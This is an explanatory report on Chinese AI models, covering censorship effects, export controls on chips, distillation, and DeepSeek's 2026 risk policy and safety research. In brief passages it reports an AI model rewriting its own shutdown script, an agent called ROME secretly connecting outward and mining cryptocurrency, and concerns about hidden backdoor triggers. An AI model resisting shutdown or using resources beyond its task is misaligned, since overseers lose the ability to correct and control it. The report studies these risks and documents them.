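In November 2025, the security company CrowdStrike tested whether mentioning subjects that are sensitive in China affected the security of code written by DeepSeek's R1. It used a copy of the full model so that DeepSeek's filters could not affect the results. It combined 50 programming tasks with 121 variations in context, some of which mentioned sensitive subjects, and ran each of the 6,050 prompts five times. Another AI model then checked the code for security flaws. Without the sensitive words, 19 percent of R1's programs had flaws. When the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, 27.2 percent did.

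R1 also refused 45 percent of requests to write code for Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans, while the Western models almost always complied. In some cases R1 planned the whole program in its reasoning and then declined to write it.

CrowdStrike suggested that training the model on political rules had the side effect of making it write worse code when certain subjects came up. It didn't think DeepSeek had intended this. The explanation is plausible but unproven. The figures are for a model from January 2025, so they may not hold for DeepSeek V4 or Kimi K3.

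Users can remove some of the censorship trained into Chinese models. To make R1 1776, Perplexity identified about 300 subjects that Chinese censors restrict and trained DeepSeek's R1 further on 40,000 prompts about them. Perplexity, judging its own product, reported that the new version answered freely and reasoned as well as before. Volunteers also publish "uncensored" copies of models, which answer many requests that the originals refused, including dangerous ones. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) found that 38 percent of the uncensored copies it identified were based on Chinese models, mostly Qwen. But a model that no longer refuses can still repeat the Chinese government's view of Taiwan, so companies should test what a model says as well as what it refuses.

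### What governments have banned

Most foreign restrictions apply to DeepSeek's app or to government devices, and they leave other people's copies of the weights alone.

| Government | Date | What it restricted | Effect on locally run weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | January 2025 | DeepSeek's processing of Italian users' data | None |
| Australia | February 2025 | DeepSeek products on federal government devices | None outside government |
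| South Korea | February to April 2025 | New downloads of the app | None |
| Berlin's data protection authority | June 2025 | Reported the app to Apple and Google as unlawful | None |
| United States | December 2025 | AI developed by DeepSeek or High-Flyer in Defense Department systems | Covers copies inside the department |

The American defence law goes furthest because it applies based on who developed the AI. It appears to cover a DeepSeek model even when it runs on a military server with no connection to China.

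A general ban on Chinese models' weights would be much harder to enforce than rules to stop cloud companies from hosting the models or public bodies from buying products that contain them, because people could keep or share the copies they already had. According to Mozilla, which campaigns for open technology, Washington debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

The European Union's AI Act applies the same rules to general-purpose models from every country, including China. It exempts freely licensed models from some documentation requirements unless they pose a "systemic risk", which it presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. K3 probably doesn't qualify as freely licensed because of the commercial condition in its licence.

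### How much foreign users depend on China

The security argument for restricting Chinese models rests partly on flaws that users can't see. A developer could train a model to behave badly only when a prompt contains a particular phrase, and ordinary testing might never include that phrase. Nobody has publicly documented a deliberate trigger in a major Chinese model, but CrowdStrike's results show that even an accidental one can go unnoticed for months.

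Others worry more about industrial power. *Two Loops* (Luong 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, argues that cheap open models attract users abroad, whose work improves the models and brings in more users. The argument is strongest for Qwen, which has a large community of outside developers, and weaker when a company such as Cursor keeps its improvements to itself.

Users who dislike the next Chinese model can keep the old one or switch to an American one. Meta's share of open-model traffic on OpenRouter fell from 37.4 percent in January 2025 to zero a year later, so a leading position there can disappear quickly. Open models can also reduce dependence on a few American companies. *Hugging Face CEO* (Stan, 2026) reports that Hugging Face used a Chinese model to investigate a break-in that involved American models.

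The difficulty of switching away from a Chinese model depends on what the user has built. A developer who sends requests through a router may need to change only one line of code. Cursor would have to repeat much of its training on a new base, and in 2026 few American open models were as large as Kimi K3. If Beijing stopped future releases, companies like Cursor could keep using the weights they had, but without a new base their products would gradually fall behind.

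## Training frontier models under US chip controls

Chinese developers have trained most of their best-known models on Nvidia chips, although US export controls have restricted sales of the company's fastest chips to China since October 2022. Developers have used chips they already owned, rented computers abroad and designed models that need less computing power, while smugglers have brought in an unknown number of banned chips. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 targets the overseas rentals, which Moonshot depends on more than its rivals do.

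### The US rules since 2022

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that writes US export controls, rates chips by total processing performance (TPP). TPP is the number of trillions of calculations a chip can do per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each value it calculates with. Nvidia's H100, launched in 2022, does about 1,979 trillion 8-bit calculations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800. The newer B200 has a TPP of about 36,000.

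| Date | Change in the US rules |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | The fastest chips, including Nvidia's A100 and H100, need a licence for China. Nvidia responds with the A800 and H800, which have slower links between chips |
| November 2023 | New limits cover the A800 and H800 too. Overseas units of Chinese companies also need a licence |
| December 2024 | Controls extend to high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips use |
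| January to May 2025 | The Biden administration issues a worldwide licensing system, the AI Diffusion Rule, and the Trump administration declines to enforce it |
| April to July 2025 | Washington blocks the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia made for China, then agrees to allow it again |
| January 2026 | BIS begins to consider licences for the H200 case by case |
| November 2026 | Chips for overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies on a large scale need a licence |

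According to BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the first controls were meant to restrict exports that would advance China's military modernisation and surveillance. For four years they left a large gap, because BIS had decided in 2009 that selling computing over the internet was not an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. A Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary could therefore rent H100s from a Malaysian owner without a licence, although it needed one to buy them, as BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) reminded exporters in May.

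The November rule narrows that gap by controlling the chips that go into the data centre. According to an alert by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), anyone who ships advanced chips needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use them to provide more than 12 million TPP to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China. This limit is equivalent to about 760 H100s or 330 B200s. Data centres that share work over a network count as one. The requirement applies worldwide, and data centres that already exceed the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

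The rule also requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exemption for qualifying American companies. It formally abolishes most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including its control on exporting model weights. The US dropped that control a month after China proposed its own export controls on models.

The limit is low for training. High-Flyer's cluster of 10,000 A100s, which it built before any of these rules, has about four times as much TPP. A data centre at the limit, running at 40 percent of its peak 16-bit speed, would take a year to do 10²⁵ calculations. That is about three times the number used to train DeepSeek's V3, but only a tenth of the level at which China's draft export list would treat a model as sensitive.

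A developer could use several unconnected data centres, each below the limit. That would help it answer users' requests, since a few dozen chips can run even a very large model. Training is much harder to split between them because thousands of chips need to exchange results constantly.

### What Chinese companies can buy today

Under US rules, the best Nvidia chip a Chinese company can import is the H200, an H100 with more and faster memory. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allows case-by-case licences for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000, which excludes the B200. The exporter must show that American customers won't face delays, and shipments to China can't exceed half the number sold for use in the United States. An independent American laboratory must test each shipment.

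Licences led to few deliveries at first. Li (2026), in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*, described them as negligible in July, even though more Chinese buyers had been approved. Sales then rose to $2.4 billion in the quarter to 25 October. On 17 November Colette Kress, who was then running Nvidia, told investors without giving a reason that the company had stopped shipping these chips to China and had no current plans to resume, according to *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (Reuters, published by AsiaOne, 2026).

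Beijing has also restricted purchases. In July 2025 the CAC summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20, and two months later the Financial Times reported that the regulator had told large companies to stop ordering another weakened chip. By November 2026, about 600,000 H200s were being held in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports, though several big internet companies had received about 10,000 each. US rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so the chips there had presumably passed the American controls. That month, Beijing restricted the H200 more tightly than Washington did, at least until Nvidia stopped shipping.

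### Stockpiles, rented computers and smuggling

Chips bought before an export control took effect remain legal to use. High-Flyer bought its A100s before the 2022 controls, and DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, a chip that Nvidia could sell to China until late 2023. Large internet companies stocked up too. The Financial Times reported in August 2023 that Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and Tencent had ordered $5 billion worth of Nvidia chips.

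A stockpile loses value as newer chips appear. One B300, from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, does 16-bit calculations as fast as seven A100s, so High-Flyer's 10,000 A100s match about 1,400 B300s. The A100s also use much more electricity for the same work, and broken ones are hard to replace.

Renting abroad gave start-ups access to newer chips without the cost of building a data centre. Moonshot prefers foreign suppliers, and KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026) cites a report by The Information that Nvidia chips abroad were decisive for Kimi K3. 陳威睿's *路透：算力禁令加防蒸餾 中國AI模型延期* (2026) reports that Moonshot has since cancelled a $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre. At an assumed $4 per chip-hour, the $150 million would have rented about 4,300 chips for a year, 13 times the new limit.

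Nvidia had begun to discourage such rentals before the rule came out. *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that Nvidia had told foreign cloud companies to earn at least 51 percent of their revenue outside China. Nvidia has since asked its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand, according to the Financial Times. Moonshot is looking for more capacity in Europe, but the licensing rule applies there too, so it would need a licence to exceed the same limit.

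Smuggling is harder to measure. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that a Houston company and its owner had pleaded guilty to illegal exports. They had shipped, or tried to ship, at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s within eight months. At around $30,000 each, that is about 5,000 chips, half as many as one large internet company later received legally. In November 2025, prosecutors in Florida charged four people over exports that included 400 A100s.

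These cases prove that chips were smuggled but not how many reached frontier developers. Court records give only a minimum for the amount smuggled, because prosecutors find only part of the trade. The Information reported in December 2025 that DeepSeek was using smuggled Blackwell chips to develop its next model, but Nvidia said it had seen no evidence of the scheme.

A year later, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, conceded to Congress that smugglers had probably diverted some of the company's chips, according to the Associated Press's *Jensen Huang concedes that computers with Nvidia’s chips have been improperly diverted* (2026). He says Nvidia didn't know. A Republican senator has asked for the Commerce Department's letters to Nvidia to find out whether officials had warned the company about Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data-centre operator, according to Gioino's *‘Troubling and potentially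 telling’* (2026).

### Getting more from each chip

Chinese developers have also reduced the computing needed to train a model of a given quality. The mixture-of-experts design saves the most. For example, a model might have 6 billion parameters that every token passes through and 64 expert networks with 1 billion parameters each, for a total of 70 billion. If the model sends each token to four experts, it uses only 10 billion parameters per token. At six calculations per active parameter, training takes 60 billion calculations per token, compared with 420 billion for an ordinary model that uses all 70 billion parameters.

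DeepSeek's V3 goes further, sending each token in most of its layers to eight of 256 experts plus one that all tokens share. A model that used all 671 billion parameters for every token would need 18 times as much computing for the same text. Using more parameters would probably also make it somewhat better, so the saving at equal quality is smaller.

DeepSeek's second method, multi-head latent attention, saves memory while the model is answering. A model uses the earlier tokens to generate the next one, so it stores two sets of numbers, called keys and values, for each earlier token at every layer. With ordinary attention, a model with V3's dimensions would store 32,768 numbers per token per layer. With DeepSeek's method, it stores a compressed set of 576 and reconstructs the keys and values from it.

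V3 has 61 layers, so with ordinary attention, storing the keys and values for a text of 100,000 tokens at two bytes per number would take about 400 gigabytes, enough to fill five 80-gigabyte chips. DeepSeek's compressed version takes 7 gigabytes. This comparison somewhat overstates DeepSeek's advantage, because many developers already let groups of attention heads share their keys and values. With eight groups, the same text would need 25 gigabytes. The saving lets one chip serve more users at once, which frees other chips for research, but it does little to reduce the computing power needed for training.

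Low-precision arithmetic makes training cheaper. Most developers had trained with 16-bit numbers, but DeepSeek trained V3 mainly with 8-bit numbers, which take up half the memory and which an H800 can process twice as fast. The drawback is that 8-bit numbers are rounded more coarsely. In the format DeepSeek used, the next values above 16 are 18 and 20, so 17.3 becomes 18. One very large number makes the rounding worse, because the software has to scale all the other numbers down to fit it in, and the small ones lose most of their detail. DeepSeek therefore scaled numbers in small blocks, so that an extreme value affected only its own block, and added up results at higher precision. In its tests, the training error stayed within 0.25 percent of that of a 16-bit run.

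The export controls influenced some of this work directly. The H800's links between chips are slower than the H100's, so DeepSeek limited how many servers each token could be sent to and wrote software to send data while the chips were calculating. Efficient methods help a Chinese developer train a better model than it otherwise could, but they give it no lasting advantage over its rivals once they are published. DeepSeek published its methods, and American companies can use them on far more chips.

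### Chinese chips

Huawei's Ascend 910C is the best-known Chinese alternative to Nvidia's chips. The table uses the companies' published specifications and independent estimates for the 910C.

| | Ascend 910C | Nvidia H200 | Nvidia B300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit calculations per second | about 800 trillion | about 990 trillion | about 2,250 trillion |
| Memory | 128 GB | 141 GB | up to 288 GB |
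| Memory bandwidth per second | 3.2 TB | 4.8 TB | 8 TB |
| US licence for China | Not applicable | Case by case | Presumption of refusal |

The 910C has no built-in support for the 8-bit format that DeepSeek used for V3, but Huawei's next generation of chips does. In a roadmap published in September 2025, Huawei planned to release one of these chips, the 950DT, in late 2026. It was to have 144 gigabytes of memory and perform 1,000 trillion 8-bit calculations a second, less than a quarter of a B300's speed.

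Huawei compensates by connecting more chips. Its CloudMatrix system links 384 of the 910Cs and has about 1.7 times the computing power of a rack of 72 Nvidia Blackwell chips, but uses around four times as much electricity. China can supply the electricity more easily than the chips. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of the 910C in 2026. Nvidia said a month later that it had shipped 6 million Blackwell processors in four quarters, apparently counting each two-part chip as two. On those figures, Huawei's planned output would have less than a tenth of the computing power of Nvidia's shipments. Huawei doesn't publish how many chips it delivers, so it isn't clear whether it met the plan.

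Running a finished model on Chinese chips is much easier than training one on them. A fault during training can stop thousands of chips rather than spoil a single answer, and developers have spent years adapting their training software to Nvidia. Reports that a model "runs on Ascend" are therefore weak evidence that China can do without Nvidia.

| Model | Chips used for training | Use of Chinese chips |
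|---|---|---|
| Huawei's Pangu | Ascend, according to Huawei | Training and running |
| Zhipu's GLM-Image | Ascend, according to Zhipu | Training and running |
| Alibaba's next Qwen | Alibaba's own T-Head chips, at least in part | Training under way |
| DeepSeek V3 | Nvidia H800 | Running only |
| Kimi K3 | Nvidia | None confirmed in training |

GLM-Image is an image generator and much smaller than Zhipu's main language models. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train a successor to R1 on Ascend chips but went back to Nvidia chips for training after persistent failures, while still using Ascend chips to run the model.

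Alibaba's next Qwen model will be a more important test of Chinese hardware. TechNode's *Alibaba uses its own chips to train next-generation Qwen model* (2026) reports that Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, told investors on 19 November that the company was training the model on T-Head chips and that its cloud platform was also serving models on Chinese-made chips. Wu had a strong incentive to reassure shareholders, because the new US rule had appeared three days earlier and he warned on the same call that Alibaba might cut its capacity targets. The report doesn't give the number of chips or the share of the training they handle. If Alibaba used T-Head chips for the main training run of a model as large as Qwen3.8-Max, that would be the strongest evidence so far for Chinese hardware.

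### Distillation

American developers say that their Chinese competitors also save computing power by distilling American models. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of this in January 2025. In February 2026, Anthropic said it had found 16 million exchanges with its Claude models that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used for distillation. 陳威睿 reports that in September Anthropic put the number of suspect exchanges at nearly 200 million and named Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu among the companies responsible. Anthropic linked more than 23 million of them to Moonshot, according to *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI has also said that users connected with Moonshot tried to extract its models' reasoning.

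Moonshot denied in July that Kimi K3 owed its performance to distillation, and told Chinese media that the gains came from original improvements to the model's design. The denial did not rule out some distillation. On 26 November Reuters reported, citing a person familiar with the company, that Moonshot had begun distilling Google and Meta models because OpenAI's and Anthropic's had become harder to copy. Moonshot, Google and Meta did not immediately respond to Reuters.

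Anthropic's count of suspicious exchanges doesn't measure how much they helped. At an average of 2,000 tokens each, 200 million exchanges would contain 400 billion tokens, less than 3 percent of the text DeepSeek used to train V3. But good examples late in training can matter far more than their volume suggests, especially for programming and long tasks. Part of the twelvefold increase since February may come from better detection. Outsiders can't check the attributions, and Anthropic has an interest in the matter because it competes with these companies and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposes selling them powerful chips.

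Distillation probably saved Chinese developers time, as Zhu Wenjia of ByteDance accepted, and a Reuters source says that better safeguards against it have slowed Moonshot down. But it can't replace a large cluster, because a developer still has to train its own model before and after adding another model's answers.

### What the delays show about the controls

The same Reuters report has the best recent evidence on whether the controls work. Zhipu planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, in November but missed that date. It now hopes to finish training and release the model by the end of the year, but the new rule could delay that until the first quarter of 2027 or later. On 23 November Zhipu instead released GLM-5.4, which builds on an existing model with about 750 billion parameters. Zhipu says a new design makes GLM-5.4 comparable to models with 2 to 3 trillion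 parameters.

Moonshot has released a major model about every six months: K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026. Reuters' sources expect the interval to grow to a year or more if the company loses all its overseas computing, which would delay Kimi K4 until mid-2027. They say computing inside China can't make up for the loss.

The November rule can't have caused most of GLM-5.5's delay so far, because it took effect on the 19th, when a model due that month should have been almost finished. One source blamed part of the delay on anti-distillation measures, which are decisions by American companies rather than export controls. Zhipu is also less exposed to the rule because it has partly switched on its own data centre, which uses Chinese chips.

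A delay to Kimi K4 would be a much clearer effect of the rule, but the model isn't late yet. On Moonshot's usual schedule, it would come out around January. The sources' forecast of mid-2027 assumes that Moonshot loses all access to overseas computing, but it may keep some through licences or rentals below the limit. A release in early 2027 would suggest that the company had found enough computing elsewhere. A summer release would fit the forecast, although a larger and more difficult model could take that long anyway.

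The warnings from Tencent and Alibaba after the rule appeared are consistent with the forecasts. In the newsletter *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse*, Parekh (2026) expects the US lead to grow from between three and six months to about nine months. A nine-month lead would still be within the range of four to 14 months that Epoch AI has measured since 2023. The controls have never kept Chinese companies far from the frontier, but nobody knows how close those companies would have come with as many chips as they wanted. Chip shortages have hurt them, contributing to Zhipu's price rises and to the small size of Huawei's Pangu.

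Critics of the controls think they will delay Chinese developers only briefly and do the United States more harm than good in the long run. According to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026), Huang argues that restrictions could give Huawei a protected market, while licensed sales would preserve American influence. Nvidia would earn billions from those sales, but some evidence supports his argument. Since the November rule, Moonshot has planned to approach Chinese chipmakers about training its models, and each developer that moves its software to Ascend makes it easier for others to follow.

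Two facts weaken Huang's case. Beijing was already protecting Huawei's market when it held up imports of the H200, so American permission to sell would not by itself have kept Chinese buyers with Nvidia. Chinese chipmakers are also limited by how many advanced chips and how much fast memory they can make, not by a lack of customers, and other US controls restrict the equipment and components for both. The controls will speed up substitution mainly if the extra demand pays for factories that China could not otherwise have built, or helps chipmakers solve manufacturing problems that money had not already solved. Beijing has funded substitution heavily since long before 2022, so a sudden acceleration is less likely than Huang suggests.

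## DeepSeek's 2026 risk policy and the wider record on safety commitments, research and staff

Chip controls affect how soon Chinese developers can train a dangerous model. Developers still mostly decide for themselves what to do with such a model, because China's chatbot rules cover content and its draft export controls cover technology that leaves the country. On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its risk management policy, which sets out the dangers the company tests for and what it does when a model reaches a limit.

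### What DeepSeek tests for

The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation (persuading or deceiving people on a large scale), and loss of control. According to *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”* (赵, 2026), the policy defines loss of control as people no longer being able to reliably steer, modify or shut down a model. This includes a model that copies or improves itself, seeks power, or builds other AI systems on its own. DeepSeek is therefore testing for more than the national chatbot standard covers, as that standard has no entry for biological weapons or loss of control.

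Before a release, DeepSeek's evaluators ask, in order, what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the available safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, explains that a model that can deceive people but shows no inclination to is a different case from one that deceives them unprompted.

DeepSeek then compares the model with other companies' models. It does this separately for each of the four dangers, because a model with an average overall score could still be the best in the world at hacking. There are three tiers:

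- **L1:** The model is weaker than the strongest model anyone can download. DeepSeek can publish the weights after its ordinary safety checks.
- **L2:** The model matches or beats the strongest open model but not the leading closed ones. DeepSeek must analyse how close it comes to a "red line", an unacceptable level of risk, and take measures to reduce the danger. It must also consider releasing the model in stages.
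- **L3:** The model matches or beats the leading closed models. DeepSeek can publish the weights only if the analysis shows that the remaining risk is below the red line by a margin that it has documented internally.

Suppose the best closed model scores 90 on a hacking test and the best open one scores 80. A new DeepSeek model that scores 85 is L2 for cyberattacks. If DeepSeek publishes it, the best open score rises to 85, and a later model that scores 84 is only L1.

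The reasoning is that an attacker who can already download a better hacking tool gains little from a weaker one. This holds fairly well for misuse, provided the stronger model was safe enough to release. If a competitor releases a model recklessly, DeepSeek could release a slightly weaker one without the red-line analysis. The reasoning holds much less well for loss of control, because a model that resists shutdown endangers whoever runs it, even if a more capable model with the same fault is already available.

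DeepSeek may also find the closed models hard to measure. OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their services in China, so DeepSeek may have to rely on scores that its competitors publish.

### Why open release needs its own approval

DeepSeek tests every model it plans to publish with its server filters switched off, because those filters don't come with the weights. A model approved for the company's website and API therefore does not automatically qualify for open release.

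ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that in an outside evaluation in November, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40 percent of tests without the filters and 12 percent with them.

Switching off the filters doesn't reproduce everything an attacker can do, because someone with the weights can also train the model further to remove its refusals. OpenAI tested for this before it released its gpt-oss models in August 2025, by training versions of the larger model to be as good as possible at biology and hacking. The published accounts of DeepSeek's policy mention no such test.

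### Who can stop a release

DeepSeek's AI science and technology ethics committee must approve the weights of an L2 or L3 model. The committee has at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs, drawn from management and the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. It invites outside experts when necessary. The people who evaluate a model must be independent of those who manage its release.

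The minimum of seven members probably comes from China's 2023 rules on ethics review. These require organisations that do ethically sensitive AI research to set up a committee of at least that size, and call for some members to come from outside the organisation. DeepSeek may have given a second role to an ethics committee that it needed anyway.

If the committee finds the remaining risk unacceptable, DeepSeek can pause the release, switch to another version of the model or remove the dangerous capability, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026). Moonshot had already tried the last option in October, when it removed hacking-related material from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro while keeping general programming skills. In Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the model scored 81.0 percent, compared with 90.5 percent for a similar version without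 the changes, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). It still scored higher than the previous Kimi model, so the filtering slowed the growth of its hacking ability but did not reverse it.

The policy would probably stop few releases today. A DeepSeek model would reach L3 only if it were as good as the leading closed models, and Chinese models usually trail those by months. L2 is more likely, but it also depends on what competitors have published. Moonshot said it would release K3.1 Pro's weights by 4 November, and a DeepSeek model weaker than K3.1 Pro in all four areas would be L1.

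Founder Liang Wenfeng's control of the company also limits the committee, because its members include managers who work for him. 刘 doubts whether AI companies will keep such promises when safety conflicts with commercial interests. For DeepSeek, safety could also serve commercial interests, because the company can still earn money through its API from an L3 model that it withholds from download.

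### How it compares with OpenAI's policy

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets risk tiers for the same four dangers, but adds radiological and nuclear weapons to the chemical and biological ones. Both lists closely follow the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, which also calls these dangers "systemic risks". DeepSeek may therefore have written its policy partly with European regulators in mind.

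The two companies differ more in how they judge a model. The 2025 version of OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework defines its tiers mostly by what a model could help someone do. In biology, for example, a model reaches the "High" level if it could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. That threshold stays the same when a competitor releases a stronger model, but OpenAI reserved the right to relax its safeguards if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable protection.

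| | DeepSeek | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Basis for the tiers | Comparison with other developers' models | Mostly the harm a model could enable |
| Numerical limits | None; experts judge | Few; mostly descriptions of what a model can do |
| Who decides | Ethics committee, for open release at L2 and L3 | Executives, advised by a safety group and overseen by a board committee |
| Outside experts | When necessary | A separate section of the framework covers their input |
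| Legal backing | No specific Chinese requirement to publish such a policy | California requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it |

Legal backing matters most. Since January 2026, California has been able to fine a large developer that breaks its own published framework. DeepSeek, by contrast, would risk embarrassment if it ignored its policy, and outsiders might not notice. The company has promised a model card for every general-purpose release, stating the risks it evaluated and its reasons for publishing, but it hasn't promised to publish the analysis of an L3 model's safety margin.

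American policies are often weak as well. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve published frameworks and found many commitments too vague for anyone to tell whether a company had kept them. The median score was about 18 percent, and a company that combined the best practices of all twelve would have scored 54 percent. The *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), from the US non-profit Future of Life Institute, criticises Google DeepMind for leaving it unclear who there could stop a release without the executives' consent, a criticism that also applies to DeepSeek.

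### What Chinese developers had promised before

Zhipu made the most specific promise, two and a half years before DeepSeek's policy. In May 2024 it was the only Chinese company among the 16 that first signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. MiniMax and another Chinese start-up, 01.AI, joined later. The signatories agreed to set limits on the risks they would tolerate, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those limits. They also agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in February 2025. The British and South Korean governments announced the commitments, but they are voluntary (Carnegie Endowment, 2025), and neither government can penalise a company that breaks them.

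Zhipu appears to have missed the deadline. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the American research group METR, lists twelve published policies, none from mainland China. METR was still updating the list at least seven months after the deadline, since it includes a September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's policy. DeepSeek has now published a policy, though it wasn't among the Seoul signatories.

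In December 2024, DeepSeek and 16 other companies signed AI safety commitments organised by China's AI Industry Alliance, an association with close ties to the government. The companies promised to test their models for severe threats, be open about what the models can and can't do, and set up teams or other structures to manage risk. The Carnegie Endowment notes that the commitments closely resemble the Seoul text. The Chinese commitments are also voluntary, so a signatory that does nothing faces no known penalty.

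DeepSeek has since published something on each point. Its September 2025 paper in *Nature* on the R1 model described tests in which people tried to provoke harmful answers. *Model Mechanism and Training Methods of DeepSeek* explained how the company trains its models and mentioned the risks of misuse. The new policy disclosed the ethics committee, two years after the promise. DeepSeek was slow to follow through, but the promise set no deadline.

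The policy also borrows categories of red lines from the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework 2.0, by the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing-based safety organisation. The framework is not binding. Companies don't sign it, and they can adopt as much of it as they like.

The first version, from July 2025, sorted models into three zones. Models in the green zone could be used normally, while those in the yellow zone needed stronger safeguards and a controlled release. Developers should suspend development or deployment of models in the red zone. These limits didn't depend on what competitors had released. DeepSeek has kept the idea of a red line but uses competitors' models to decide how closely to examine a new model.

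The government-backed AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 of September 2025 has a similar title and is easy to confuse with this document. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that it paid more attention than its predecessor to catastrophic risks and the dangers of open-source models. The framework is guidance and doesn't require developers to run any particular test, but it showed companies that officials now took these subjects seriously.

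### What the companies research

Work on AI safety covers very different problems. Content safety means preventing insults, pornography, illegal advice or politically forbidden answers. Researchers studying dangerous capabilities or loss of control examine whether a model could help with a biological weapon, break into a computer network or escape supervision. The table gives some examples from 2025 and 2026, but it is too small to show how common each kind of work is.

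| Work | Who did it | Main subject |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard | Alibaba | Content safety |
| Safety tests in the R1 paper | DeepSeek | Mostly content safety |
| Data filtering for K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | Hacking |
| Report on the ROME agent | Alibaba | Capabilities, with a section on loss of control |
| Frontier risk reports | Shanghai AI Laboratory | Dangerous capabilities and loss of control |
| Tests of 15 Chinese models | CAICT, a government research institute | Safety and security |
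| Assessment of DeepSeek V4 Pro | Concordia AI, paid by DeepSeek | Systemic risks |

Qwen3Guard (2025) is an example of content safety research. Alibaba's Qwen team trained small models to label conversations as safe, unsafe or controversial. The third label helps because companies differ on what they consider unsafe. To find controversial examples, the team trained one strict and one lenient model, then picked the cases where the two disagreed. One version judges finished text, and another checks each token as the chatbot writes it, so the service can stop an answer halfway.

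The models cover 119 languages and dialects, and the largest has 8 billion parameters. In Alibaba's tests, they matched or outperformed earlier filters in English, Chinese and several other languages. Most of the categories they check for, such as violence and self-harm, would suit a company in any country, but they also check for politically sensitive topics. Alibaba published the weights, which could help foreign companies that run Chinese models without the developer's own filters.

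Alibaba's best-known evidence on loss of control appeared in *Let It Flow* (2025), a paper about another subject. It describes how a group of Alibaba researchers trained ROME, an agent that writes code and runs commands. During training, Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged the group's servers for probing the internal network and producing traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining. The researchers first suspected an ordinary break-in, but when they compared the alert times with the training records, they found that the traffic coincided with the agent's own actions. ROME had opened a hidden connection to an outside computer and diverted some of the chips to mining, although its tasks required neither.

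The researchers then collected examples of unsafe behaviour and used them to train the agent to avoid it. Their short account doesn't let outsiders rule out other causes, such as something in the training tasks that suggested mining. The researchers were trying to build a better agent, not testing when agents break rules, so the incident provides little evidence of how often this happens.

The Shanghai AI Laboratory has done more systematic work. Its first risk report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), tested models from several countries for seven dangers, including hacking, deception, self-replication and collusion between AI systems. No model crossed a red line, but most reached the yellow zone for manipulation. Liu, Yu and colleagues updated the report under the same title in February 2026. All 21 authors gave the laboratory as their affiliation, so the report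 is not evidence of what Chinese companies do.

State institutes and universities also provide much of China's public representation on AI safety abroad. The China AI Safety and Development Association, founded in February 2025, describes itself as the counterpart to other countries' government safety institutes, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). It is a network of existing institutions, including Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory.

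The assessment of DeepSeek V4 Pro is harder to classify. DeepSeek commissioned it, but according to Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), Concordia AI designed and ran the tests, and DeepSeek could not revise or veto the findings. The two agreed on the fee in advance. These are good terms for an outside evaluation, though Concordia AI also helped write the framework that DeepSeek took its red-line categories from. A second evaluator with a different background would be a useful check.

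### Who works on safety

DeepSeek's policy shows that the company has a safety team and a policy team, since both have members on the ethics committee. Neither ChinaTechNews nor 智东西's *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (2026) names the committee's chair or gives the size of either team. The committee must have at least seven members, but this is a poor guide to staffing because they have other jobs and may spend only a few hours on each release.

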